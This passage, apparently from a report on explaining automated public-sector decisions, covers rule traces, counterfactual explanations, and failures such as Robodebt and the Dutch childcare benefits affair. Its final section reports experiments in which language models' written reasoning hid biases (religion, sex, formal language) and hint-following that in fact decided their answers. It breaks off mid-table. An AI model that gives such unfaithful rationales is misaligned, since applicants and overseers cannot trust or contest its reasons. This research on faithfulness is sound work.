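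These figures measure the program, and a trace for one household could be shorter or longer. If housing benefit had as many definitions per line as family benefits, it would have nearly 400 definitions. The true number may be higher, because the 1,500 lines for family benefits include the text of the law, while the 7,000 for housing benefit seem to be code alone. But no household's calculation uses every definition. There are six ways of calculating the benefit, with separate rules for tenants, home buyers and residents of hostels and similar accommodation, so a tenant's trace can leave out the rules for the other two groups. A full trace could still easily run to a hundred lines or more.

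A trace from this program would also have a more basic problem, because the program is a replica. When the researchers presented it in 2022, the national family benefits fund calculated the real payments with two other systems. One was a COBOL program from around 1997, whose published code the researchers found unreadable, and the other's code was unpublished. If the replica and the real systems gave different results for a tenant's benefit, an explanation based on the replica could be clear but would misrepresent how the benefit was actually calculated.

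### What to leave out

Long traces are a general problem in programming. *Adaptable Traces for Program Explanations* (2021) observes that traces grow quickly even for small programs and become less useful as explanations. It proposes operations for simplifying them step by step.

Catala's explain command simplifies its graph automatically. It merges consecutive arithmetic operations, combines duplicate steps and removes many variables that only pass on a value, but it keeps the inputs. A programmer can switch the simplification off, but according to the help text the result is very verbose. How much the command merges depends partly on a threshold that is arbitrary, according to a comment in the code.

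This kind of simplification chooses what to show by the structure of the calculation, but a recipient needs to see what could be wrong. For a tenant, the explanation can leave out rules for home buyers and most of the intermediate arithmetic. It should keep the recorded facts, the article that set each important figure, and any exception that would have raised the benefit but did not apply because of a fact the tenant can check. In the mother's case, this test keeps Article 3 and drops Article 4, which would only have lowered her allowance. A program can find the exceptions that would have raised the amount by recalculating it with each one applied. It cannot detect which recorded facts are out of date, so it has to show her the entry about her partner and let her correct it.

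## Turning a trace into an answer to a person's question

Programs could answer questions about their own reasoning as early as the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. When it asked for a fact, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see the rules behind it. These answers suited doctors, who could judge whether a rule made medical sense.

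The mother in the previous section expected a child allowance of 260 euros and received 200. She wants to know why she did not get the higher amount and whether the authority has the right facts about her. A list of the rules the program applied answers neither question directly.

### Questions about a tax decision

Zuurmond and colleagues built a question-driven method for ALEF, a tool the Dutch tax administration uses to turn legislation into software. ALEF's rules are written in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that legal experts can read and a computer can run.

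An ALEF system consists of three models. The object model describes the people and things involved, the rule model contains the rules, and the service model lists the inputs and outputs. The same variables appear in all three. For example, a payment date can be a property of a payment, a condition in a rule and a field in the input. The method uses these shared variables to join the models into a graph, a network of points and connecting lines. It then reduces the graph to what a particular kind of reader needs and fills in the values from one case. To answer a question, the software follows the lines from the decision back to the rule that produced it, and from there to the variables in the rule's conditions.

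The researchers list five questions that someone can ask about a single decision. The mother's case shows how the answers differ:

| Question | What it asks for | Answer for the mother |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The decision and the data behind it | 200 euros, for two children and a parent with a partner |
| Why? | The reasoning behind the decision | Article 2 sets the rate at 100 euros, and 2 × 100 is 200 |
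| Why not? | The reason an alternative did not result | Article 3 would give 260 euros, but only to a parent who lives alone |
| What if? | The decision for different data | Without the partner, 260 euros |
| How to? | A way to reach a desired decision | To receive 260 euros, live alone |

Five more questions concern the system as a whole, such as which data it can use and how it generally reaches a decision.

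Zuurmond and colleagues tried the method on the system that calculates tax interest. The intended users include support staff who talk to taxpayers, and they choose from fixed questions. The "what" questions produce tables of the decisions, the personal data with their values, and the rules used. The "why" answer gives the late-payment rule and the conditions that the case met, including the date of the payment specification. In the published demonstration, the link to the law leads to article 30h of the General State Taxes Act as it stood on 1 January 2023. Someone has to add the source to each rule for such links to work. A taxpayer whose interest concerned another year might also need a different version of the article.

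The other group, the experts who encode the law, can ask, for example, whether the system can produce every output it is supposed to. If it can't, the answer shows which variables it cannot derive, such as the start and end dates of the interest period. An expert can then repair the gap before it affects a taxpayer. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) similarly describes a framework that explains what the rules inferred and uses people's interpretations of those explanations to help refine the rules.

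The graph's main limitation is that it shows how things are related but cannot recalculate anything. Zuurmond and colleagues report that it can answer "what" and "why" questions but not "what if" or "why not". It presumably can't answer "how to" questions either, since those require trying out different data. It also can't compare two conditions, so it would not detect the contradiction in a rule that required an income both below 1,000 euros and above 2,000. The evaluation in the thesis behind their work found the same weaknesses in logical checks and hypothetical scenarios. The researchers suggest connecting the graph to the live decision system, which could do the recalculating.

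The lack of a "why not" answer is a serious gap for someone considering an objection. A "why" answer lists the conditions that the case met, which works for tax interest because a person owes it when certain conditions are met. But a refusal or a reduced amount often results from a condition that was not met. In the mother's case, only a "why not" answer would lead her to the recorded partner.

### What an answer can leave out

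A short answer has to leave out most of the trace but keep everything that matters. *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, by Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, defines a minimal explanation in logical terms, as a set of rules and facts from which the conclusion follows, with nothing redundant in it. The paper's example uses three simplified traffic rules: drivers must have their lights on in bad weather, must have them on in the dark, and must pay a toll on Austrian federal highways. Explaining why lights are compulsory when the weather is bad or it is dark requires both rules about lights. The definition excludes the toll rule, which is true but irrelevant to that conclusion.

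A conclusion can have several minimal explanations, and Ciabattoni and colleagues call the full set of alternatives the complete explanation. Suppose SVB finds that the father was not insured and that his child is over the age limit, either of which is enough to refuse child benefit. A refusal letter that mentions only the insurance would be faithful and clear, but he could spend weeks proving that he was insured and still be refused because of his child's age.

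One extra sentence would prevent this: "Even if you had been insured, we would have refused, because your child is too old." Computer scientists call this a semi-factual explanation. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) contrasts semi-factual explanations, which use facts that are irrelevant to the outcome, with counterfactual explanations, which use relevant ones. Authorities rarely have a reason to mention facts that made no difference, but a person deciding whether to object may be planning to base the objection on one.

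### Missing facts and conflicting rules

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases, not covered so far, in which the system reaches no result. The system it describes advises law enforcement agencies on whether EU rules allow them to share or process personal data. An official describes the situation on a form, and the system suggests whether the action is permitted, prohibited, obligatory or optional.

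The researchers encode each legal rule as two queries. One checks whether the rule applies to the situation at all, and the other checks whether the situation meets the rule's conditions. If no rule applies, the system tells the official that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations. Otherwise there are three kinds of result:

- **Decided:** the situation meets the conditions of at least one rule, and all such rules are compatible. A permission and an obligation, for example, together give an obligation. The system shows the legal provisions behind the conclusion.
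- **Contradictory:** the situation meets the conditions of rules that conflict, such as a permission and a prohibition. The system shows the conflicting rules and asks the official which should prevail.
- **Indecisive:** at least one rule applies, but the situation does not meet the conditions of any. The system asks for more information.

In a contradictory case, the Toulouse system stops and lets the official handling it decide, and the official's answer becomes a temporary rule that an expert later validates. Catala also stops when two exceptions conflict, but a programmer has to settle the priority in the code. The Toulouse approach is quicker, but it lets an official, possibly without legal training, interpret the law for a single case. If an authority used this approach for benefits, its explanation should mention the official's choice, because the claimant might have good grounds to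 dispute it.

For indecisive cases, the system must work out which facts to ask for. It turns each applicable rule into a decision tree that tests one condition at each branching point. Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, for example, allows the processing of sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary, subject to safeguards, and based on one of three grounds: the law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has made the data public.

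A simple method follows the tree until a condition fails, then requests information about that condition. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues point out two problems with this. If the form has no information about necessity, the system requests it and detects only on the next run that all three grounds are missing too. The method also starts with the rule whose tree it got furthest through, which can be misleading. Suppose two rules have ten conditions each. One fails only its second condition, while the other passes seven and fails the last three. The method starts with the rule that fails three conditions, even though the other fails only one.

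Their improved method removes each failed condition from the rule and tests the rest, until all the remaining conditions are satisfied. One question can then cover all the failed conditions. Sometimes the method has to remove other conditions too. For example, if the form does not connect the user to a police agency, testing whether that agency has jurisdiction is pointless.

A benefits authority could use the same method to request a missing fact before refusing someone. The pensioner in the remission example, whose age nobody had entered, would then get a question instead of a refusal. The official would still need to use judgement, because the queries return "no" both when a condition is false and when nobody has entered the information.

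A default rule can also stop the system from asking for a missing fact. Because Article 10 allows processing only under certain conditions, the researchers add an implicit rule that prohibits processing sensitive data. The permission overrides this rule when its conditions are met. If nobody has entered whether the processing is necessary, the permission fails and the prohibition remains. The published algorithm would treat this case as decided, so the system would report a prohibition without asking whether the processing is necessary. Benefit rules often have a similar form, because people are entitled only if they meet the conditions. If a programmer encoded refusal as the default, the system could refuse a claim because the file was incomplete.

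The Toulouse system is a proof of concept with a small set of rules, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a large scale with real data. It explains a decided case by giving the conclusion and the legal provisions. An official who has just filled in the form already knows the facts, but a citizen who received the result would need the explanation to include them.

### What would have changed the result

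Huang and Grote (2026) write in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations have become the standard way to help people understand decisions made by learned models. Often an algorithm searches for a version of the person's data that is as close as possible to the original but gives a different result. The method doesn't require looking inside the model, so it is useful when the model is opaque.

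In a rule-based system the calculation can be much simpler. The woman who applied for tax remission had a recorded income of 1,610 euros, against a limit of 1,574. If *d* is the reduction she would have needed, then:

1,610 − *d* ≤ 1,574, so *d* ≥ 36

The explanation would be: "If your income had been 36 euros lower, it would have met the limit." The rule accepts an income equal to the limit of 1,574 euros, so a difference of exactly 36 euros is enough.

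When a decision depends on several facts, the program can search for the smallest change that would alter the result by running the rules again with different data. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are 10 ways to change one fact and 45 ways to change two. Catala's interpreter takes 150 milliseconds to calculate one household's family benefits, so at that speed all 55 runs would take about eight seconds. Amounts of money allow many more changes, but for a simple limit the program can solve for the threshold directly, as above.

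The woman can use the 36 euros to work out what income would have met the limit, but not to check whether the recorded 1,610 was correct. Suppose a second applicant earns 1,510 euros, but the official mistyped it as 1,610. The program calculates from the recorded figure, so both women receive the same explanation, even though only the second has good grounds to challenge the refusal over her income.

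Huang and Grote explain this difference by separating recourse from contestability. Recourse means changing a future decision, for example by meeting a condition before applying again. Contestability concerns a past decision, and they define it as giving a person enough information to base a demand on that the decision be revoked. They conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They write about opaque learned models, but the cases of the two women show that the problem with data errors remains even when the rule is fully visible.

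The figure is still useful to someone who has found an error, because it shows how large the error has to be to change the decision. If the woman's payslip shows 1,590 euros, the record is wrong by 20 euros, but correcting it would leave her above the limit.

The two purposes also call for different counterfactuals. Much of the technical work on recourse tries to restrict counterfactuals to changes that a person can make. "If you had reached pension age" is useless as advice, so a system designed for recourse would leave it out. But for a man who has reached pension age and whose record says otherwise, it may be the most useful sentence in the letter. Similarly, the mother's answer, "live alone", would be strange advice to a couple, but it alerts her to a mistake about her household. For someone considering an objection, it would be better to select facts that they can check, whether or not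 they can change them.

Counterfactuals can also reveal an objectionable rule, even when all the recorded facts are right. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, a report on the Dutch data protection authority's April 2026 draft guidance, describes a Finnish man whose loan application was rejected automatically. After asking for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. An explanation limited to changes he could make would have left out both his sex and his native language. Huang and Grote's pessimism therefore seems right for errors in the data, but less so for decisions that depend on something they should not.

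To make counterfactuals more useful for contesting decisions, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own. The second applicant could enter the 1,510 euros she actually earns and see whether the refusal would change. Steketee and colleagues report that officials interviewed for the remission tool were also interested in simulating the effects of an action or a rule change. An authority that offered this to citizens would have to make clear that a favourable simulation is not a decision, and that the person still has to prove the new figure.

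### Matching the answer to the doubt

Van Engers and de Vries (2019), in *Governmental transparency in the era of artificial intelligence*, developed a framework for assessing how well public authorities explain legal decisions. They found that a more interactive explanation could improve communication with citizens and offer more insight into the components of the decision, the calculations, and the sources of law that contain the rules.

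These make a reasonable checklist for what an explanation should contain. For the mother, the components include her two children and the recorded partner, the calculation is 2 × 100, and the sources are Articles 1 to 3. The tax interest answer gives the conditions and a link to the law. The Toulouse system provides the law without the facts, and the remission tool does the opposite.

An explanation can meet all three criteria and still be hard to read. According to PPC Land's summary, the Dutch draft guidance gives "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as an example of technical jargon to avoid. It recommends saying plainly that the authority or company rejected the application, and that the amount requested had the greatest influence on the decision. It also cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation.

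Interactivity is useful because people doubt different things about a decision. Someone who suspects a wrong fact should start by asking "what", and the answer should give the source and date of each fact. The remission test, for instance, uses income from two months earlier, so a figure that looks wrong may just be old. Someone who doubts the legal basis needs to ask "why", and the answer should link to the provision and show intermediate conclusions such as "not a resident", so that the person can spot a wrong legal category.

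"Why not" is the best question for someone who expected a different result, because the answer identifies the condition that prevented it. Asking "what if" then shows whether correcting a fact would be worth the effort. "How to" mainly helps people who accept the decision and are considering a new application, but the threshold it gives can also help someone contesting the decision judge whether an error is large enough to matter.

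The Dutch authority expects clear explanations to reduce unnecessary objections, because people who know which factors count can better estimate their chances. That is plausible for the woman who really earns 1,610 euros, but a good explanation should make the woman who earns 1,510 more likely to object. A third applicant might accept both the income and the limit but think the official should have made an exception for her. The five questions would help her only if someone had recorded how the official weighed her circumstances.

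## Errors that a trace does not reveal

An automated decision can be wrong even when its trace is perfect, because the software starts from facts and rules that people or other systems supplied. If an authority solved all the technical problems described so far, its software would record every step, the source and date of every fact, every exception that did not apply and the article of law behind every rule. Its letters would report what actually determined the result, without the reasons that a language model might invent. The supplied facts and rules could still contain errors.

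### Wrong facts and wrong categories: Robodebt

A wrong fact looks the same in a trace as a right one, as with the father whose job was missing from his insurance records. The Australian government made mistakes of this kind on a very large scale in a debt recovery scheme called Robodebt. Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits, says the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

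The agency, then called the Department of Human Services (DHS), was looking for people who had declared too little income while on benefits. Its software compared what they had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. It treated the average as the person's income in each fortnight. But under the Social Security Act, entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

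Take a man who earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, lost his job, and received benefit for the other half with no income at all. To keep the sums simple, suppose he could earn 150 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit and lost 50 cents for every dollar above that. (The man and these two figures are invented.) His trace would look like this:

| Step | Source | Calculation | Result |
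|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tax office | Employer's total for the year | 13,000 dollars |
| 2 | Averaging rule | 13,000 ÷ 26 fortnights | Income of 500 dollars a fortnight |
| 3 | Income test | (500 − 150) × 0.5 | Overpayment of 175 dollars a fortnight |
| 4 | Debt rule | 13 fortnights × 175 | Debt of 2,275 dollars |

The arithmetic and the 13,000 dollar figure are both correct, but he owes nothing because he earned nothing in any fortnight for which he claimed benefit. DHS would also have added a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to 2,502.50 dollars.

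The mistake in step 2 is both factual and legal. The software recorded an income of 500 dollars for fortnights in which he had none, because it treated an annual average as fortnightly income in the legal sense. A reader can notice this only if the trace includes step 2. If a separate program had done the averaging, the trace might begin with "income: 500 dollars a fortnight, source: tax office", and the figure would look official.

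Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and asked employers for details where necessary. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online version of the scheme.

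The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of 1.751 billion. Further compensation followed, and the total cost to the government has passed 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". According to APRA's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Act's provisions on calculating income.

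A perfect trace would have been a great improvement for the people affected, since the debt notices did not explain the calculation at all. Some people could still tell that something was wrong. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, told the Commission that her debt was obviously an error, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Proving an error was harder. DHS asked people about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since gone out of business.

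An expert with access to the rules could also fail to object. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme's business rules in 2017 and concluded that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Officials at first gave the Ombudsman only a later opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed them for the 2014 advice, they dismissed it with a false account of how the scheme had changed. He then decided not to raise legality in his report.

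In a number of cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual debts, decided that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight and set the debts aside. DHS corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish. The Ombudsman and the tribunal both knew about the averaging step, but only the tribunal members compared it with the Act.

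Many errors of qualification are less clear-cut than this one. If an official decides that the father is not a resident, a perfect trace shows "resident: false", the official's name and perhaps the facts the official considered about the father's home and work. Someone has to make the legal judgement again to find out whether the official was right.

### Wrong encodings

When a program encodes the law wrongly, every step in the trace still matches a rule in the program. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani looked for such errors in French housing benefit. Their study, published in English as *Rules, Computation and Politics*, identifies three types of choice that programmers make unnoticed when they translate law into code: imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation (making something disappear from view).

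To produce the replica described earlier, a lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing code together, and legal research and other programming took another 120. The researchers also interviewed ten officials from the ministries that oversee the benefit. Merigoux and colleagues give three examples of programmers' choices that show up in the forms applicants fill in:

- The form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it makes the calculation easier.
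- The form simplifies the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people.
- A borderline case between two kinds of housing benefit, which works in the applicant's favour, may have escaped notice.

A trace would show the date of conception like any other input, with no sign that a programmer had chosen to ask for it. It would record only the family situation the applicant selected, even if none of the options fitted. If the programmers overlooked the borderline case, the trace would have no step for it.

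Sometimes the published law itself contains a mistake. One ministerial order on housing benefit gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47, and another omitted a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022, after the researchers' work revealed them. A program that copied the first order exactly would have produced a trace with an accurate citation and a figure almost eight times too high.

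The supervising ministries are badly placed to find such problems because they have no access to the national family benefits fund's code and lack the expertise to inspect or replicate it. If the fund reports that it cannot program a rule, ministry officials rewrite the rule to fit the software. Gaps between law and code also exist outside France. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, traced discrepancies in the development of a profiling algorithm for Polish labour market policy.

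Catala's developers found a simple example of a missing rule in the official simulator for French family benefits. Article L755-12 of the Social Security Code exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap for these benefits. Merigoux and colleagues report that OpenFisca, the open-source project that contains the simulator's code, had left this exception out. A trace for such a family would have shown its income, the cap and a correct comparison of the two.

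The program in the mother's case, by contrast, contained the exception that would have raised her allowance, so a full trace could show why it had not applied. Even a perfect trace cannot reveal an exception that nobody encoded. The OpenFisca error affected a simulator, so it may have given families wrong estimates without changing what they received.

A rule that a system omits can be hard to find even in the law itself. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines the rules that determine whether a South Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. The government introduced a new size test in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. That provision is in an addendum to the decree, not in its main text. A system built without it would have wrongly rejected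 some companies in 2016, even though its trace would have cited the correct article in the correct version.

Bae compared an encoding of these rules with 10,901 yearly statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. Adding the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. Comparing many cases therefore revealed the omission, although the trace of any single case would have looked fine.

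### How testing finds what one trace cannot

Authorities usually test their software on cases that staff write by hand. Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, observes that this works well for standard cases but makes it difficult to cover all the exceptions. *CUTECat* presents a tool that generates the cases automatically for programs written in Catala. It uses a technique called concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic", which works as follows:

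1. The tool runs the program on some starting facts and notes every condition that the program tests on the way to a result.
2. It reverses the last condition that it has not yet reversed.
3. It asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, for facts that fit the new combination.
4. It runs the program on those facts and repeats the process until it has tried every possible path or run out of time.

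The paper's example is a simplified income tax. The normal rate is 20 per cent, households that earn no more than $10,000 pay 10 per cent, and households with three or more children pay 15 per cent. The tool generates four cases:

| Case | Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 0 | Tax of $0 at the 10 per cent rate |
| 2 | $0 | 3 | Conflict between the two exceptions |
| 3 | $10,000.01 | 2 | Tax of $2,000 |
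| 4 | $10,000.01 | 3 | Tax of $1,500 |

Case 2 shows that the law does not specify a rate for large families on low incomes. Someone who read only the trace of case 3 would have no reason to suspect this gap, because that household qualifies for neither exception.

For the Catala version of French housing benefit, the tool generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time. It can automatically detect when a program crashes, reaches a conflict or fails to produce a value, but a lawyer has to compare the results with the law to check that the amounts are correct. At one minute per case, that would take about 3,100 hours, so in practice lawyers could check only a sample. The tool also handles dates and lists only partially, so it may miss cases that depend on them.

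A more basic limit is that the tool explores only the conditions written into the program. If a Catala program lacked the exception for overseas families with one child, the tool would not generate a case to test it. Finding a missing rule requires comparing the program with something outside it, such as a second implementation by people who have read the law independently.

Catala's developers ran test cases through both their own program and the official simulator, and the results agreed. They found the OpenFisca error, a missing exception, only when they inspected OpenFisca's 365 lines of code for the benefit. Their test cases had presumably not included a high-earning overseas family with one child. A tool like CUTECat could probably have generated such a case, because the Catala program contained the exception and the tool is designed to reach every path through a program. Running that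 case through both programs would then have shown the difference.

Bae points out that this approach can miss a misreading that both readers share. Bae also cites Australian research in which legally trained people encoded the same copyright statute differently unless they had first agreed on its key terms. A difference between two programs therefore shows where to look, but a lawyer still has to decide which one is right.

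Bae addresses this by comparing programs with records of real outcomes. Bae's reading of a disputed paragraph in the Korean transitional provision differed from the alternative in 189 of the yearly statements, and the companies' disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. This is useful evidence of how people apply the rule, but Bae does not treat it as settling what the law means, because companies and officials can also share a mistake.

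### Rules that run wrongly and steps that nobody takes

A slight difference between the program that made a decision and the program that explains it is harder to notice than an outdated version of the rules, which is easy to spot in a trace that records the version. Tests with CUTECat showed that Catala programs translated into Python rounded some numbers differently from Catala's own interpreter. An authority that calculated benefits with the Python version and explained them with the interpreter could have sent letters with amounts that didn't match the payments. CUTECat's developers reported the problem and supplied a fix.

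Robodebt had cruder faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. A trace that listed both names would have helped people catch the double counting, because a person with only one job that year would notice the second employer.

Procedural errors are less visible because a trace records what the system did, such as sending a letter, but not whether the recipient received it. DHS wrote to former recipients at addresses on file that were often years old. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. A trace for the others would read "letter sent, no reply, averaging applied", which looks like a fair procedure and an uncooperative recipient.

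A trace could make a debt look better founded than it was. Some people logged in and confirmed the annual income shown on the screen because it was correct. DHS had not warned them that it would average this figure and use it to raise a debt. The line "recipient confirmed income" would be accurate, but a reviewer could easily take it to mean that the person had accepted the basis of the debt.

A trace does not show that an official skipped a required step, such as a hearing, unless a programmer has encoded the requirement. Without that code, a reviewer needs a separate list of the steps the law requires to notice the omission.

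### Discretion: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance and settles the final amount later. For years it applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay it. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, many of them left with debts they could not pay. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that they had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

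Suppose that a couple's childcare costs 10,000 euros a year. The benefit covers 80 per cent, so they receive 8,000 euros and should pay 2,000 themselves. They can prove that they paid 1,500. (These figures are invented.)

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State abandoned its earlier case law, which had supported the all-or-nothing approach. It ruled that the tax administration could set the benefit in proportion to the costs that parents had demonstrably paid, and that it had to weigh the parents' interests before reclaiming money. For the couple, the difference would be:

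| | All-or-nothing approach | After the 2019 rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Proven costs | 9,500 of 10,000 euros | 9,500 of 10,000 euros |
| Benefit due | 0 euros | 80% of 9,500 = 7,600 euros |
| Amount to repay | 8,000 euros | 400 euros, or less if repayment would be disproportionate |

The affair involved both a strict reading of the statute and a failure to use discretion, because that reading left the authority no room to consider whether repayment was reasonable. A perfect trace from 2018 would have shown the unproven 500 euros, the rule and the resulting debt of 8,000 euros. The parents could have checked every line and found nothing wrong. A lawyer could have seen that the software treated a small shortfall like a total failure to pay, but would have found that the country's highest court for such cases agreed with that treatment.

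The methods for finding encoding errors would not have helped much either. A second team that followed the case law would have encoded the same rule. Records of past decisions would have matched the program closely, since officials had applied the same strict approach for years. Finding the error took people who kept arguing that the law allowed a less strict approach and a court willing to change its mind.

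Since 2019, the authority has had to weigh the parents' circumstances, which is difficult to encode. Bae gives an example from Germany, where hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures, and health insurers can refuse a hospital if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will reach the number. Over the four years of decisions Bae examined, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that remained entitled rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program that compared each site's number with the threshold would have been wrong about a growing share of them, even though its traces would have shown no error.

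Software can require an official to enter a reason before reclaiming money, which leaves some evidence that someone considered the question. But an official can type "no special circumstances" in a few seconds without opening the file, and the trace would show the same words if the official had spent an hour on it.

### Selection before the trace begins

Officials can find a missing receipt only in the files they check. The Dutch tax administration used a learned model, called the risk classification model, to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, the officials did not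 learn why the model had given an application a high score.

Suppose two families each fail to prove 500 euros of their costs, and the model selects only the family without Dutch nationality. The trace of the decision about that family starts when the official asks for receipts, and everything in it may be correct. The other family keeps its benefit and has no reason to complain. Neither family's trace would show why they were treated differently.

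Adding the risk score to the trace would help a little, because the family would know that a model had selected them. But a score doesn't show whether the model selects some groups too often. Finding that out requires figures on all applicants, including those the model didn't select, and preferably a random sample of checks for comparison. The random control group in the British model for Universal Credit advances is useful for this reason.

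Government agencies around the world, not only in the Netherlands, have wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud after using detection algorithms, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026). Gilman describes these systems as opaque and largely unaccountable to the people they affect.

### What a trace still makes possible

Traces are still useful. The man in the Robodebt example needs no training to object to step 2, because he knows that he earned nothing after he lost his job. If DHS had sent every recipient those four lines, many more people would probably have understood the error in the first months of the scheme. They would still have needed evidence, but they could have asked their former employers for the dates they worked instead of trying to guess how DHS had calculated the debt.

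A trace with links to the law would have helped lawyers even more. Government lawyers advised in 2019 that the Act gave no basis for assuming that a person's average income was their actual income. The averaging step would therefore have linked to no provision, or to one that didn't support it. In the Dutch case, a lawyer could have used the trace to find the exact provision behind the all-or-nothing approach and argue for a different reading.

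The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated processes work, give people a clear path to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions. Experts with access to the rules can look for errors that no individual recipient could find, but they also need to compare the rules with the law, which the Ombudsman failed to do properly in its 2017 report.

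The table lists the five kinds of error, followed by unfair selection, which happens before the decision.

| Error | What a perfect trace shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts | The recorded value, its source and its date | A person who knows the true facts, and evidence such as payslips |
| Facts in the wrong legal category | The category, and who or what assigned it | A fresh legal judgement on the same facts |
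| Statute misread or wrongly encoded | The rule as encoded and the article it cites, but no sign of a missing rule | Legal review, generated test cases, an independent implementation and records of real outcomes |
| Rules run wrongly or a procedural step missed | The version of the rules and the steps the system took | A second run on another system, a list of required steps and proof that letters arrived |
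| Discretion or proportionality not exercised | At most, a reason that an official entered | An official with the power and time to weigh the circumstances, and a court that can review the result |
| Unfair selection for a check | Nothing, or only a risk score | Figures on everyone who applied, and a random sample of checks |

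## Reasons written by language models

A trace shows the steps that produced a result, even when it contains an error. A language model's written reasons are not guaranteed to do this. A language model is a learned system that generates text piece by piece. If an authority asked one to decide a case and explain the decision in a letter, the letter could be clear and legally sound but omit the factor that determined the decision.

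### Why a model's reasoning is not a trace

In a rule-based system, the engine (the program that runs the encoding) uses the result of each step in later steps. In the remission example, the comparison of the applicant's income with the limit disabled granting.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model takes it into account as it continues. But the application also influences the answer directly, and the model may leave out factors that mattered. For example, it might write that an applicant's income is too high when clumsy English in the application decided the outcome.

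*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation omits factors that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites factors that did not. The explanation about income is incomplete because it omits the clumsy English. It is also unsound if the income made no difference.

### What experiments have found

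Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. They made two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic, such as the applicant's religion, and asked each model to decide both. If the decisions changed more often in one direction than chance would explain, the characteristic had influenced them. Another model checked whether the written reasoning cited the characteristic. The researchers counted an influence as unstated if the reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

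The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical financial details, the reasoning for one version described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, while the reasoning for the other treated it as outweighed by good credit. Five of the seven models favoured women, but this preference did not appear in their reasoning. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications in formal language by 4.4 percentage points.

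An applicant who received either letter about the debt would have found a correct figure and a plausible argument. The researchers could see the influence only by comparing many pairs. The effects are small, and the researchers could not completely rule out other differences between the versions. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked at whether a model's final answer is as open as its preceding reasoning. He gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models chose the answer in the hint over the correct one in 10,506 cases:

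| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
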